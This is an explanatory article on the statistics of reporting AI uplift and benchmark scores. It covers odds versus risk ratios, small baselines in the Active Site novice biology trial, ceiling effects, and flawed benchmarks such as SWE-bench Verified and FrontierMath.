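With a baseline of exactly 5%, this gives 4.16 ÷ (0.95 + 0.208) = 3.6. The same formula converts the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 into roughly 2.4 to 5.3, but this treats the baseline as known when it is an estimate.

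Reporting 4.16 instead of 3.6 is a fairly mild overstatement, and the paper's main conclusion still holds. The mistake becomes serious when someone applies the 4.16 to a task that people can often do without help. The table keeps the odds ratio at 4.16 and changes only the baseline.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.0 points | 4.0 |
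| 5% | 18.0% | 13.0 points | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51.0% | 31.0 points | 2.5 |
| 50% | 80.6% | 30.6 points | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94.3% | 14.3 points | 1.2 |

At a 50% baseline, an odds ratio of 4.16 means only 1.6 times the success rate. Multiplying 50% by 4.16 gives 208%, which is obviously wrong. At a 20% baseline, the same error gives 83% instead of 51%, and a reader could easily believe the 83%.

The adjusted accuracies are also lower than most of the paper's scores for individual tasks. On Fragment and the two question sets compared above, assisted novices scored between 27.7% and 77.8%. The adjusted figures may be lower because they describe a typical question and a typical participant, while the task scores are plain averages over everyone's answers. On hard tests, a few easy questions can pull the average well above the typical result. If this explanation is right, "from 5% to 17%" fairly summarizes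 the statistical model but is a poor guide to what the novices scored.

### A precedent from cardiology

Medicine had a well-known case of the same confusion. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) studied whether doctors refer patients with chest pain for catheterization, an examination of the heart with a thin tube. They concluded that a patient's race and sex each influenced the decision. The result that attracted attention was an odds ratio of 0.6.

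News reports treated this as a ratio of referral rates. *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), an article for medical professionals, said that women were referred 60% as often as men, and black patients 60% as often as white patients. *Misunderstandings about the effects of race and sex on physicians' referrals* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 1999) corrected the misreading five months later, in the journal that had published the study.

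An odds ratio of 0.6 means roughly 60% as many referrals only when referrals are rare. The figures below are worked examples, not the study's rates.

| If doctors refer this share of men | An odds ratio of 0.6 gives this share of women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 63% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 94% |

The news reports exaggerated the gap in referrals whatever the true rates were, most of all when doctors refer nearly everyone. In the last row, a reader who believed the 60% figure would expect doctors to refer 54% of women, but they refer 84%.

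The corrected figure, "94% as many referrals", can also mislead, because it makes the disparity sound trivial. In the last row, 10% of men and 15.6% of women go without a referral, so women miss out about 1.6 times as often as men. That ratio is more relevant to someone worried about patients who need the examination and don't get it. The difference is 5.6 percentage points whether one counts the patients who get a referral or those who don't.

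Unlike the example in the last row, most AI evaluations have a low baseline and an odds ratio above 1, so the distortion tends to be smaller. It will grow as control groups get better at the tasks.

### For and against odds ratios

Given this record, it may seem strange that statisticians keep using odds ratios. They have good reasons to.

The most practical one is logistic regression, the standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up the effects of AI access, question difficulty and participant ability in log odds, then converts the total into a probability. The result always lies between 0% and 100%, however many effects the model includes. A model that multiplied success rates directly could predict impossible values. For example, a risk ratio of 3.4 applied to a 40% baseline predicts a success rate of 136%. Logistic regression gives the effect of AI access directly as an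 odds ratio, which is probably how 4.16 arose.

Odds ratios also show an equally strong effect whether researchers count successes or failures. For the rise from 5% to 17%, the odds ratio is 3.9 for success and 1 ÷ 3.9, or 0.26, for failure. Risk ratios lack this symmetry. Success becomes 3.4 times as common and failure 0.87 times as common, so a researcher who counts failures appears to find a much weaker effect.

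In some studies, the odds ratio is the only usable measure of the five. Suppose investigators collect 100 successful cyberattacks and 100 failed ones, and check how many attackers in each group used AI. They cannot calculate a success rate, because they chose to make half the attacks in the sample successful ones. The odds ratio is still correct, because it does not depend on how many attacks of each kind they collected.

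However, hardly anyone thinks in odds. Readers mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates, as happened in the cardiology reports, and this always makes the effect look bigger than it is.

A less familiar objection to odds ratios is that the ratio for a whole test need not be the average of the ratios for its parts. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard and half are easy, and AI multiplies the odds of success by exactly 4 on every question. Success rises from 20% to 50% on the hard half and from 80% to 94.1% on the easy half. Over the whole test, it rises from 50% to 72.1%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.6, even though the comparison is correct and unbiased. The percentage-point difference for the whole test, 22.1, is exactly the average of the differences for the hard half (30) and the easy half (14.1). Two teams could therefore analyse the same experiment correctly and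 report different odds ratios, because one adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and the other didn't.

The arguments in favour mostly concern the analysis, and the ones against mostly concern how readers interpret the result, so a paper can use one measure for analysis and another for reporting. Zhang and colleagues did this elsewhere in their paper. To study how participants worked, they recorded yes-or-no features of the written notes, such as whether someone had found and fixed a serious error. They fitted logistic models to these features, then converted the results to probabilities and reported the differences. Access to models raised the rate of major error correction by 37.2 percentage points, with an interval of 5.6 to 66.5. Readers can understand that result and its uncertainty without knowing what odds are, and the 4.16 would have been clearer if it had been converted in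 the same way.

### Wording traps

Ordinary phrases for these measures are easy to confuse. Each line of the table starts from the same 5% baseline.

| Wording | New success rate |
|---|---|
| "Up 3 percentage points" | 8% |
| "Up 3%" | 5.15%, though some writers mean 8% |
| "Three times the odds" | 13.6% |
| "Three times as many successes" | 15% |
| "Three times more successes" | 15% to most writers, 20% if taken literally |
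| "Up 300%" | 20% |

Writers can always replace the ambiguous "three times more" with "three times as many", which has only one meaning. "Three times more" literally means four times the baseline, but it is also used loosely to mean three times the baseline. This difference of one baseline matters most for small multiples and little for large ones. "One time more" would literally mean a doubling, but on the looser reading it would mean no change.

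*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on OpenAI's figures by the Russian technology site ixbt.com, says that agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per day. It describes this rise with a phrase that translates literally as "11 times more". That is the normal way to express a ratio in Russian, and 5.7 ÷ 0.5 is 11.4, but the correct English translation is "11 times as much". The increase is about 1,040%, not 1,140%.

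Confusing percentage points with percent causes the larger errors. The agents gained 23 points on the shorter tasks, but a headline saying "up 23%" would mean a rise from 23% to 28.3%. On the longer tasks, "up 22%" would mean a rise from 13% to 15.9%, when the actual success rate was 35%. Writing "points" prevents this, and so does printing the two success rates side by side, which also lets readers calculate any of the five measures.

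## Why small baselines produce extreme and unstable ratios

A ratio divides by the baseline, so the same gain produces a larger ratio when people succeed less often without AI. If AI raises the success rate from p₀ to p₀ + d, the relative change is d ÷ p₀ and the risk ratio is 1 + d ÷ p₀. In the table, the gain is always 5 percentage points and only the baseline changes.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative change | Risk ratio |
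|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | +10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 25% | +25% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 10% | +100% | 2 |
| 1% | 6% | +500% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | +5,000% | 51 |
| 0% | 5% | Undefined | Undefined |

In every row, AI adds five successes per 100 attempts. The ratio grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero.

Small errors in the baseline also change the ratio more when the baseline is low. Suppose people succeed 6% of the time with AI and 1% without it, a ratio of 6. Measuring the baseline as 0.5% would give a ratio of 12, and measuring it as 1.5% would give 4. If the rates were 55% and 50%, the same half-point errors would change the ratio from 1.10 to only 1.11 or 1.09. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.50% to 62.7% is a 125-fold improvement, but it would have been 157-fold if the first score had been 0.40%.

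Some reports give only an upper limit for a low baseline. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models completed under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. The gain is more than 35 points and the ratio is more than 8, but the ratio could be much higher because "under 5%" could mean 4% or almost nothing.

The arithmetic above would apply even if researchers knew both success rates exactly. In practice, they estimate these rates from a limited number of people, and when few of those people succeed, the ratio is mostly noise.

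### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI helps novices do practical biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone and without instruction.

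An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The internet-only group's devices and network blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had the same four-hour training in using language models before the assignment.

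Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Participants used pseudonyms, and two couriers with no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those from both groups. The team also wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group.

The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production (with a harmless virus) and RNA quantification. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production).

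The team planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to do this. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per group would have a 90% chance of a statistically significant result (90% power). Others also expected a large effect. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

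| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.00 |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The virologists came closest on the ratio even though their forecasts of the two success rates were the furthest from the result. Scoring the forecasts by ratio alone would have wrongly ranked them first, although Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy.

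So few people finished that the team had to change its significance test. The test it had registered relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when successes are rare. Before unblinding, the team switched to Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts. The result was P = 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the nine successes in the AI group about 76% of the time.

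### How much of the 0.79 is chance?

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study. For ratios, statisticians calculate it on a logarithmic scale, because halving and doubling are equally strong effects. The ratios 0.5 and 2 are not equally far from 1, but their natural logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, are equally far from 0.

If a of the n₁ people with AI succeed, and c of the n₀ people without it, then approximately:

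standard error of ln(risk ratio) = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀)

For the trial, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The risk ratio is (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79, and its logarithm is −0.236.
2. The standard error is √(0.250 − 0.013 + 0.200 − 0.013) = √0.424 = 0.651.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −0.236 − 1.276 = −1.512 to −0.236 + 1.276 = 1.040.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives a range of 0.22 to 2.83.

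The published interval, 0.24 to 2.62, uses the Koopman method, which copes better with small counts, but it is still wide. The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Almost all of the standard error comes from the small success counts, 4 and 5. If the same nine successes had come from 100 times as many people, the standard error would have been slightly larger, at 0.67. A trial with thousands of participants can still produce a very imprecise ratio if very few of them succeed. With the same participants, the standard error for the cell-culture task was only 0.13, because 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it. At the planned success rates, the main outcome would have had about 14 and 31 successes and a standard error of 0.28.

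The table shows how much one or two people can change the ratio. The control group stays at 5 of 76 while the number of successes in the AI group varies, and the intervals come from the formula above.

| Successes with AI (of 77) | Difference | Risk ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.0 points | 0.39 | 0.08 to 1.97 |
| 4 (the result) | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.22 to 2.83 |
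| 6 | +1.2 points | 1.18 | 0.38 to 3.72 |
| 8 | +3.8 points | 1.58 | 0.54 to 4.61 |

Two more successes among AI users would have changed the result from 21% worse to 18% better. The same change on the cell-culture task would have moved the ratio only from 1.25 to 1.29. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

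### Two opposite misreadings

Concluding from the trial that AI did not help would be a misreading. The team calculated afterwards that, with the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, so the trial had about a 64% chance of missing an effect that nearly doubled the number of novices who finished.

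The trial is still good evidence against the large absolute gains that many people expected. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes both the 21.6-point gain in the plan and the 15-point gain in the median forecast. The trial is poor evidence about whether AI multiplies a novice's small chance of success, because the interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both of the corresponding ratios, 2.15 and 2.25. With such a low baseline, even a ratio of 2.25 would have meant only about 8 more successes per 100 people.

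A commentary for METR by one of the trial's authors says the result is also valuable because it established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, readers will know what baseline it started from. The commentary also warns that such trials measure the model together with people's skill at using it, and might underestimate how much AI could help users who learn to use it better.

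The opposite misreading is that AI gives "1.4 times uplift". This figure comes from a Bayesian analysis that the team added after the main results, combining all five tasks to compensate for low completion rates. The analysis estimates that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. Under the model, the probability that the ratio exceeds 1 is 85.5%, which leaves about a one in seven chance that AI makes no difference or reduces success.

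The trial's main outcome, completing all three core tasks, has a different estimate from the 1.42. The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for it, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, even though the observed ratio was 0.79. The model assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related, so it uses the better-measured tasks to adjust the poorly measured ones. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, which pulls the estimate for the full sequence above 1.

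Pooling the tasks is a reasonable way to handle sparse data, but it depends on the assumption that the tasks are alike. AI might help a lot with a step-by-step procedure and very little with choosing the right DNA fragments. The pooled estimates were broadly consistent across several versions of the model, but the estimates for individual tasks varied. A fair summary of the pooled result gives the plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 as well as the estimate of 1.4 times.

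### Cell culture and intermediate steps

The strongest result for any single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With AI (of 77) | Difference | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 | 63 | +4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
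| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | +13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | +6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 5 | 8 | +3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The cell-culture result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) in a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and P fell to 0.025. But people attended after being randomly assigned, and AI may have affected who stayed, so randomisation no longer fully protects this comparison from bias.

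The team also tested four tasks separately and didn't adjust for the number of tests, because it considered each task a measure of a distinct skill. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. The cell-culture finding still looks more credible than a single chance result among four tests, because AI users also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. These measures overlap, though, since they describe the same people doing the same task.

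The results for intermediate steps were more favourable to AI. The team divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each step except the final one in molecular cloning. In a statistical model of how far people got in each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps depend on each other. People who reach step five of a task have already passed the first four, so a few extra AI users who started a task could keep their group ahead for several steps in a row. The model of how far each person got is a better guide because it counts each participant once per task. It suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress, which could matter in a longer study, but it doesn't establish that more of them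 would have finished.

### What SecureBio and RAND found in the transcripts

Molecular cloning was the one task on which the AI group did worse. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before doing any practical work. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. It looked as though most of the 56 had failed at the laboratory bench, where a chatbot is of limited use.

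Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked this for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong fragments, another 4 used the wrong method, and only 29 could have succeeded.

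| Group used as the denominator | Share that the 12 successes represent |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to AI (77) | 16% |
| Those who requested any materials (60) | 20% |
| Those first recorded as requesting the right ones (56) | 21% |
| Those who used the right fragments and method (29) | 41% |

The 41% is an upper limit on how well novices might do at the bench if everyone started with the right plan. The 29 people who made the right choices may also have been more careful or capable than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others could have failed at the bench even with the right plan.

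The task result is still 12 successes with AI and 14 without it, but the likely explanation changes. The models gave some people wrong advice at a stage that was entirely computational, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is plausible, but it would take a new trial to measure how much more.

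### Selective headlines

When a study reports many outcomes, a headline can pick the largest ratio. In the table of five tasks, that is 1.58, for RNA quantification, which could become "AI boosts success by 58%", though it comes from eight people succeeding with AI and five without it. The ratio is even larger for partial progress on the same task, where 14 people with AI and 7 without it reached the last step before full success. A headline could call that "nearly double", but the ratio's interval is 0.87 to 4.55.

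The largest ratio in a set will often belong to a task with a low baseline, because ratios with low baselines vary the most. Suppose AI has no effect on five unrelated tasks, and about five people in each group succeed at each one. By chance alone, AI would appear to at least double the number of successes on any given task nearly one time in five, and on at least one of the five tasks about 60% of the time.

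Leaving out the baseline has a similar effect. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* gives the AI group's best core-task result in its title but not the control group's 55%. The article says that the study found no significant improvement in completing the whole workflow, but someone who sees only the title could attribute the full 69% to AI.

An "up to" figure is the maximum of a set of results, so testing more models or subjects can raise it but not lower it. UK AISI says that models now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by "up to 60%", which is a relative change. The report gives the experts' biology score as 38%, so a score 60% higher would be about 61%, a gain of 23 percentage points. In the report's summary, UK AISI also says that models are "up to 90% better" than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments,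 but it doesn't put the experts' score next to that figure.

A ratio from the same report became a stronger claim when it was repeated. UK AISI had non-experts write experimental plans for recovering a virus, some using AI and others with only the internet. It reported that the AI users had "significantly higher odds" of writing a feasible plan, with a figure of 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* turned these higher odds into "almost five times more likely".

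UK AISI didn't say "times more likely", and its passage on the result gives neither group's success rate, so readers cannot convert the odds ratio themselves. The true ratio depends heavily on the missing baseline:

| If this share succeeded with the internet alone | An odds ratio of 4.7 means this share with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54.0% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 1.6 |

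The interval is fairly narrow and well above 1, so the evidence that AI helped people write these plans is much stronger than any evidence from the Active Site trial. The two missing percentages matter because, without them, "almost five times more likely" could describe any row of the table, and it would exaggerate the effect in every row.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to print the counts. "4 of 77 against 5 of 76" shows that the groups differ by only one success. Counts also avoid rounding errors, which are worst at low baselines. Active Site gives the success rates for RNA quantification as 10% and 7%, which would make the ratio 1.43, but the underlying counts give 1.58. However, most readers can't judge from the counts alone how large the true effect might be.

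An interval on the difference shows this more directly and is usually more stable than an interval on the ratio. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeed, which they called a fivefold uplift. With groups the same size as in the original trial, that would be about 19 of 77 against 4 of 76. The formula above gives an interval of roughly 1.7 to 13 for the ratio, while the interval for the difference would be about 8 to 31 percentage points. This result would not support a confident claim of fivefold uplift, but it would clearly be a substantial gain.

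Differences have the opposite weakness. They can make a rare but serious outcome look trivial. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is only 0.4 percentage points, but if 10,000 people made the attempt, 50 would succeed instead of 10.

Pooled models extract more information from sparse data by combining tasks, but they answer a slightly different question, about an average or typical task. They are most convincing when the team chooses the model before seeing the results, because otherwise readers may wonder how many other models the team tried.

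Researchers can compare two AI models by giving both the same questions and analysing the answers in pairs. Suppose an old model answers 4 of 200 questions correctly and a new one answers 12. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, gives P = 0.07. But suppose both models got the same 3 questions right, the new model alone got another 9, and the old model alone got 1. The paired test uses only the ten questions on which the models differed. Chance would split those ten at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 about 2% of the time, so P = 0.02.

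Pairing removes the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. It helps less in estimating the size of the ratio, which is 3 in this example. The interval narrows only from about 1.0–9.1 to 1.2–7.3, because the old model still has only four successes. Pairing is also harder with people, who can't attempt the same task twice as if it were new.

The ratio is undefined when the control group has no successes, as it would have been if the Active Site trial had found 4 successes with AI and none without it. A common fix, called a continuity correction, is to add a small number to the successes and failures in both groups before calculating the ratio. The number is usually 0.5, a convention that isn't derived from the data.

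| Number added to each count | Risk ratio for 4 of 77 against 0 of 76 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 |

With the usual correction of 0.5, the approximate interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 162. The correction makes the calculation possible, and some methods for combining studies need it, but the resulting ratio mostly reflects the number the analyst chose to add. The control group's zero successes in 76 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. It is better here to leave out the ratio and report the counts and the difference, which is 5.2 percentage points with an interval of −0.6 to 12.6.

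## How bounded metrics compress gains near the ceiling

A success rate cannot go above 100%, so a high baseline leaves little room for uplift. If people succeed at a rate of p₀ without AI, the largest possible gain is 1 − p₀ and the largest possible risk ratio is 1 ÷ p₀.

| Success without AI | Largest possible gain | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 points | 20 |
| 20% | 80 points | 5 |
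| 40% | 60 points | 2.5 |
| 80% | 20 points | 1.25 |
| 95% | 5 points | 1.05 |

At a 40% baseline, an assistant that made every attempt succeed would show an uplift of only 2.5 times. A safety threshold of 5 times cannot be met on any task that people already complete more than 20% of the time.

Gains shrink well before the score reaches 100%. A model that already answers 95% of questions correctly can improve only on the remaining 5%, which are often the hardest or the most poorly written.

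### Equal steps on the logit scale

Statisticians often convert percentages to a scale that has no ceiling. The logit of a success rate is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The logit is 0 at a rate of 50%, 2.94 at 95% and −2.94 at 5%. It grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%.

Adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. From a baseline success rate of 95%, for example, the odds rise from 19 to 51.6 and the success rate rises to 98.1%. The table shows the same shift at three baselines.

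| Before | After adding 1 to the logit | Gain | Risk ratio | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points | 2.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 1.46 | 46% |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 points | 1.03 | 62% |

The improvement looks largest at 50% in points, at 5% as a ratio and at 95% in errors removed.

The scale makes the three shifts equal by assumption, and the data cannot confirm that assumption. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026), a paper on educational testing, explains why. An analyst can stretch or squeeze an ability scale in any way that preserves the order of the test-takers, adjust the description of the questions to match, and still predict exactly the same answers. The probit scale, which uses the normal curve instead of odds, also has no ceiling and often fits test data about as well, but on that scale the three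 shifts measure 0.50, 0.62 and 0.43.

### Misreadings near the ceiling

Gains on a bounded metric can shrink near the ceiling even when a model improves at a steady rate. Suppose a model starts at 5% and gains 1 logit a year. Over the next seven years, its score rises to 12.5%, 28.0%, 51.4%, 74.2%, 88.7%, 95.5% and 98.3%. The yearly gain climbs from 7.5 points to 23.4, then falls to 2.8. The early scores look like accelerating progress and the later ones like a plateau, although the model improved by the same amount each year on the logit scale. A real slowdown can produce a similar curve, so shrinking gains alone don't show whether progress is steady or slowing.

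Experts may also gain fewer percentage points than novices because they start closer to the ceiling, so a smaller gain does not show that AI helps them less. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 20% to 40.5% and experts' from 80% to 91.6%. The novices gain 20.5 points and the experts 11.6, but the experts could not have gained more than 20. Both groups gain 1 logit, and AI removes 58% of the experts' errors compared with 26% of the novices'.

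AI may still help experts less in practice, for instance because it tells them things they already know. A better test would use tasks that experts complete only about 20% of the time without AI, so that they have as much room to improve as the novices had.

Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% can sound trivial or impressive, depending on how it is reported. Accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, which is a gain of one percentage point or a ratio of about 1.01, while the number of errors halves. A person who asks an assistant ten questions a week would see an error every ten weeks on average instead of every five. A company that processes a million documents would avoid 10,000 errors.

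The change may also be noise. On a 500-question test, it means five fewer wrong answers, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to +2.5 points. A one-point difference at this level would need about 1,100 questions to be statistically significant, if the analysis treats the two sets of answers as unrelated.

### Floors above 0%

In practice, a metric's effective limits often differ from 0% and 100%. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that random guessing between two equally common answers scores 50%, and that mislabelled questions can prevent even a perfect model from scoring 100%.

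The usual correction for guessing moves the chance score to zero and leaves 100% where it is:

corrected score = (score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the chance score is 25%. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, a rise from 40% to 70% becomes a rise from 20% to 60%.

| | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
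|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40% | 20% |
| With AI | 70% | 60% |
| Difference | 30 points | 40 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.75 | 3 |
| Largest possible ratio | 2.5 | 5 |
| Share of the gap closed | 50% | 50% |

The share of the gap closed stays the same because the correction stretches the gain and the remaining room by the same factor.

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random among all the options. Someone who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the correction counts this partial knowledge as full knowledge of some questions. Someone who often picks tempting wrong answers can score below chance, which gives a negative corrected score.

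The correction also makes ratios less stable when the baseline is close to chance. The novices' virology scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 5.1% and 27.7%, have a ratio of 5.4. With the 3.1% chance score for five-statement questions, the corrected scores would be 2.0% and 25.4%, and the ratio would be about 12. With the 6.25% chance score for four-statement questions, the control group's corrected score would be negative and the ratio would be meaningless. The difference changes much less, from 22.6 points before correction to 23.3 or 24.1 after it, depending on the chance score used.

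### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

Suppose 10% of the questions on a test have the wrong answer in the key, so correct solutions to them get no credit. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions scores 81%, and one that solves 98% scores 88.2%. The faulty questions don't change the ratio of the two scores, and they shrink the difference only from 8 points to 7.2. But the better model appears to close 38% of the other model's gap to a perfect score, when it eliminated 80% of that model's errors on the sound questions. Of these three measures, the share of the gap closed is often the most informative near the ceiling, and faulty questions distort it the most.

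SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has this problem. It contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a code change, which must pass tests that the model cannot see. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

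OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned.
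- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, and the 59.4% it found faulty comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If no model could solve those 82, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and the six-point gain would be a much larger share of the possible improvement.

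| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 83.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier score as a share of the ceiling | 74.9% | 89.6% |
| Later score as a share of the ceiling | 80.9% | 96.8% |
| Share of the gap closed | 24% | 69% |

The 83.6% is only a rough guide, because models pass some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not in the problem description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of problem descriptions, which suggests that all had seen parts of the benchmark during training.

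Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month gain, so a higher score near the ceiling may reflect memorization more than skill. Because the audit examined problems that o3 often failed, it would mostly have missed tests that inflate scores by accepting wrong solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found serious problems in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

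Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, went further and repaired its faulty benchmark FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. In May 2026, it posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar.

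GPT-5.4 Pro has scores on both versions. The original scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the corrected scores come from a benchmark newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

| | Original problems | Corrected problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82.5% | +32.5 points |
| Tier 4 | 38% | 58.5% | +20.5 points |

The corrections probably explain most of the increase, though the test settings may have changed between the runs. The increase is large enough to mislead anyone who compares scores across versions. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4. That is a gain of 60 points over GPT-5.4 Pro's original 38%, but only about 39 points over its corrected 58.5%.

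The errors may also have made the models look more limited than they were. Before the corrections, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated the share of problems that models of the time could solve given many attempts. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach probably had wrong answers in the key.

### How the saturation index works

A benchmark becomes less useful once the best models get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this across 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but far from that ceiling.

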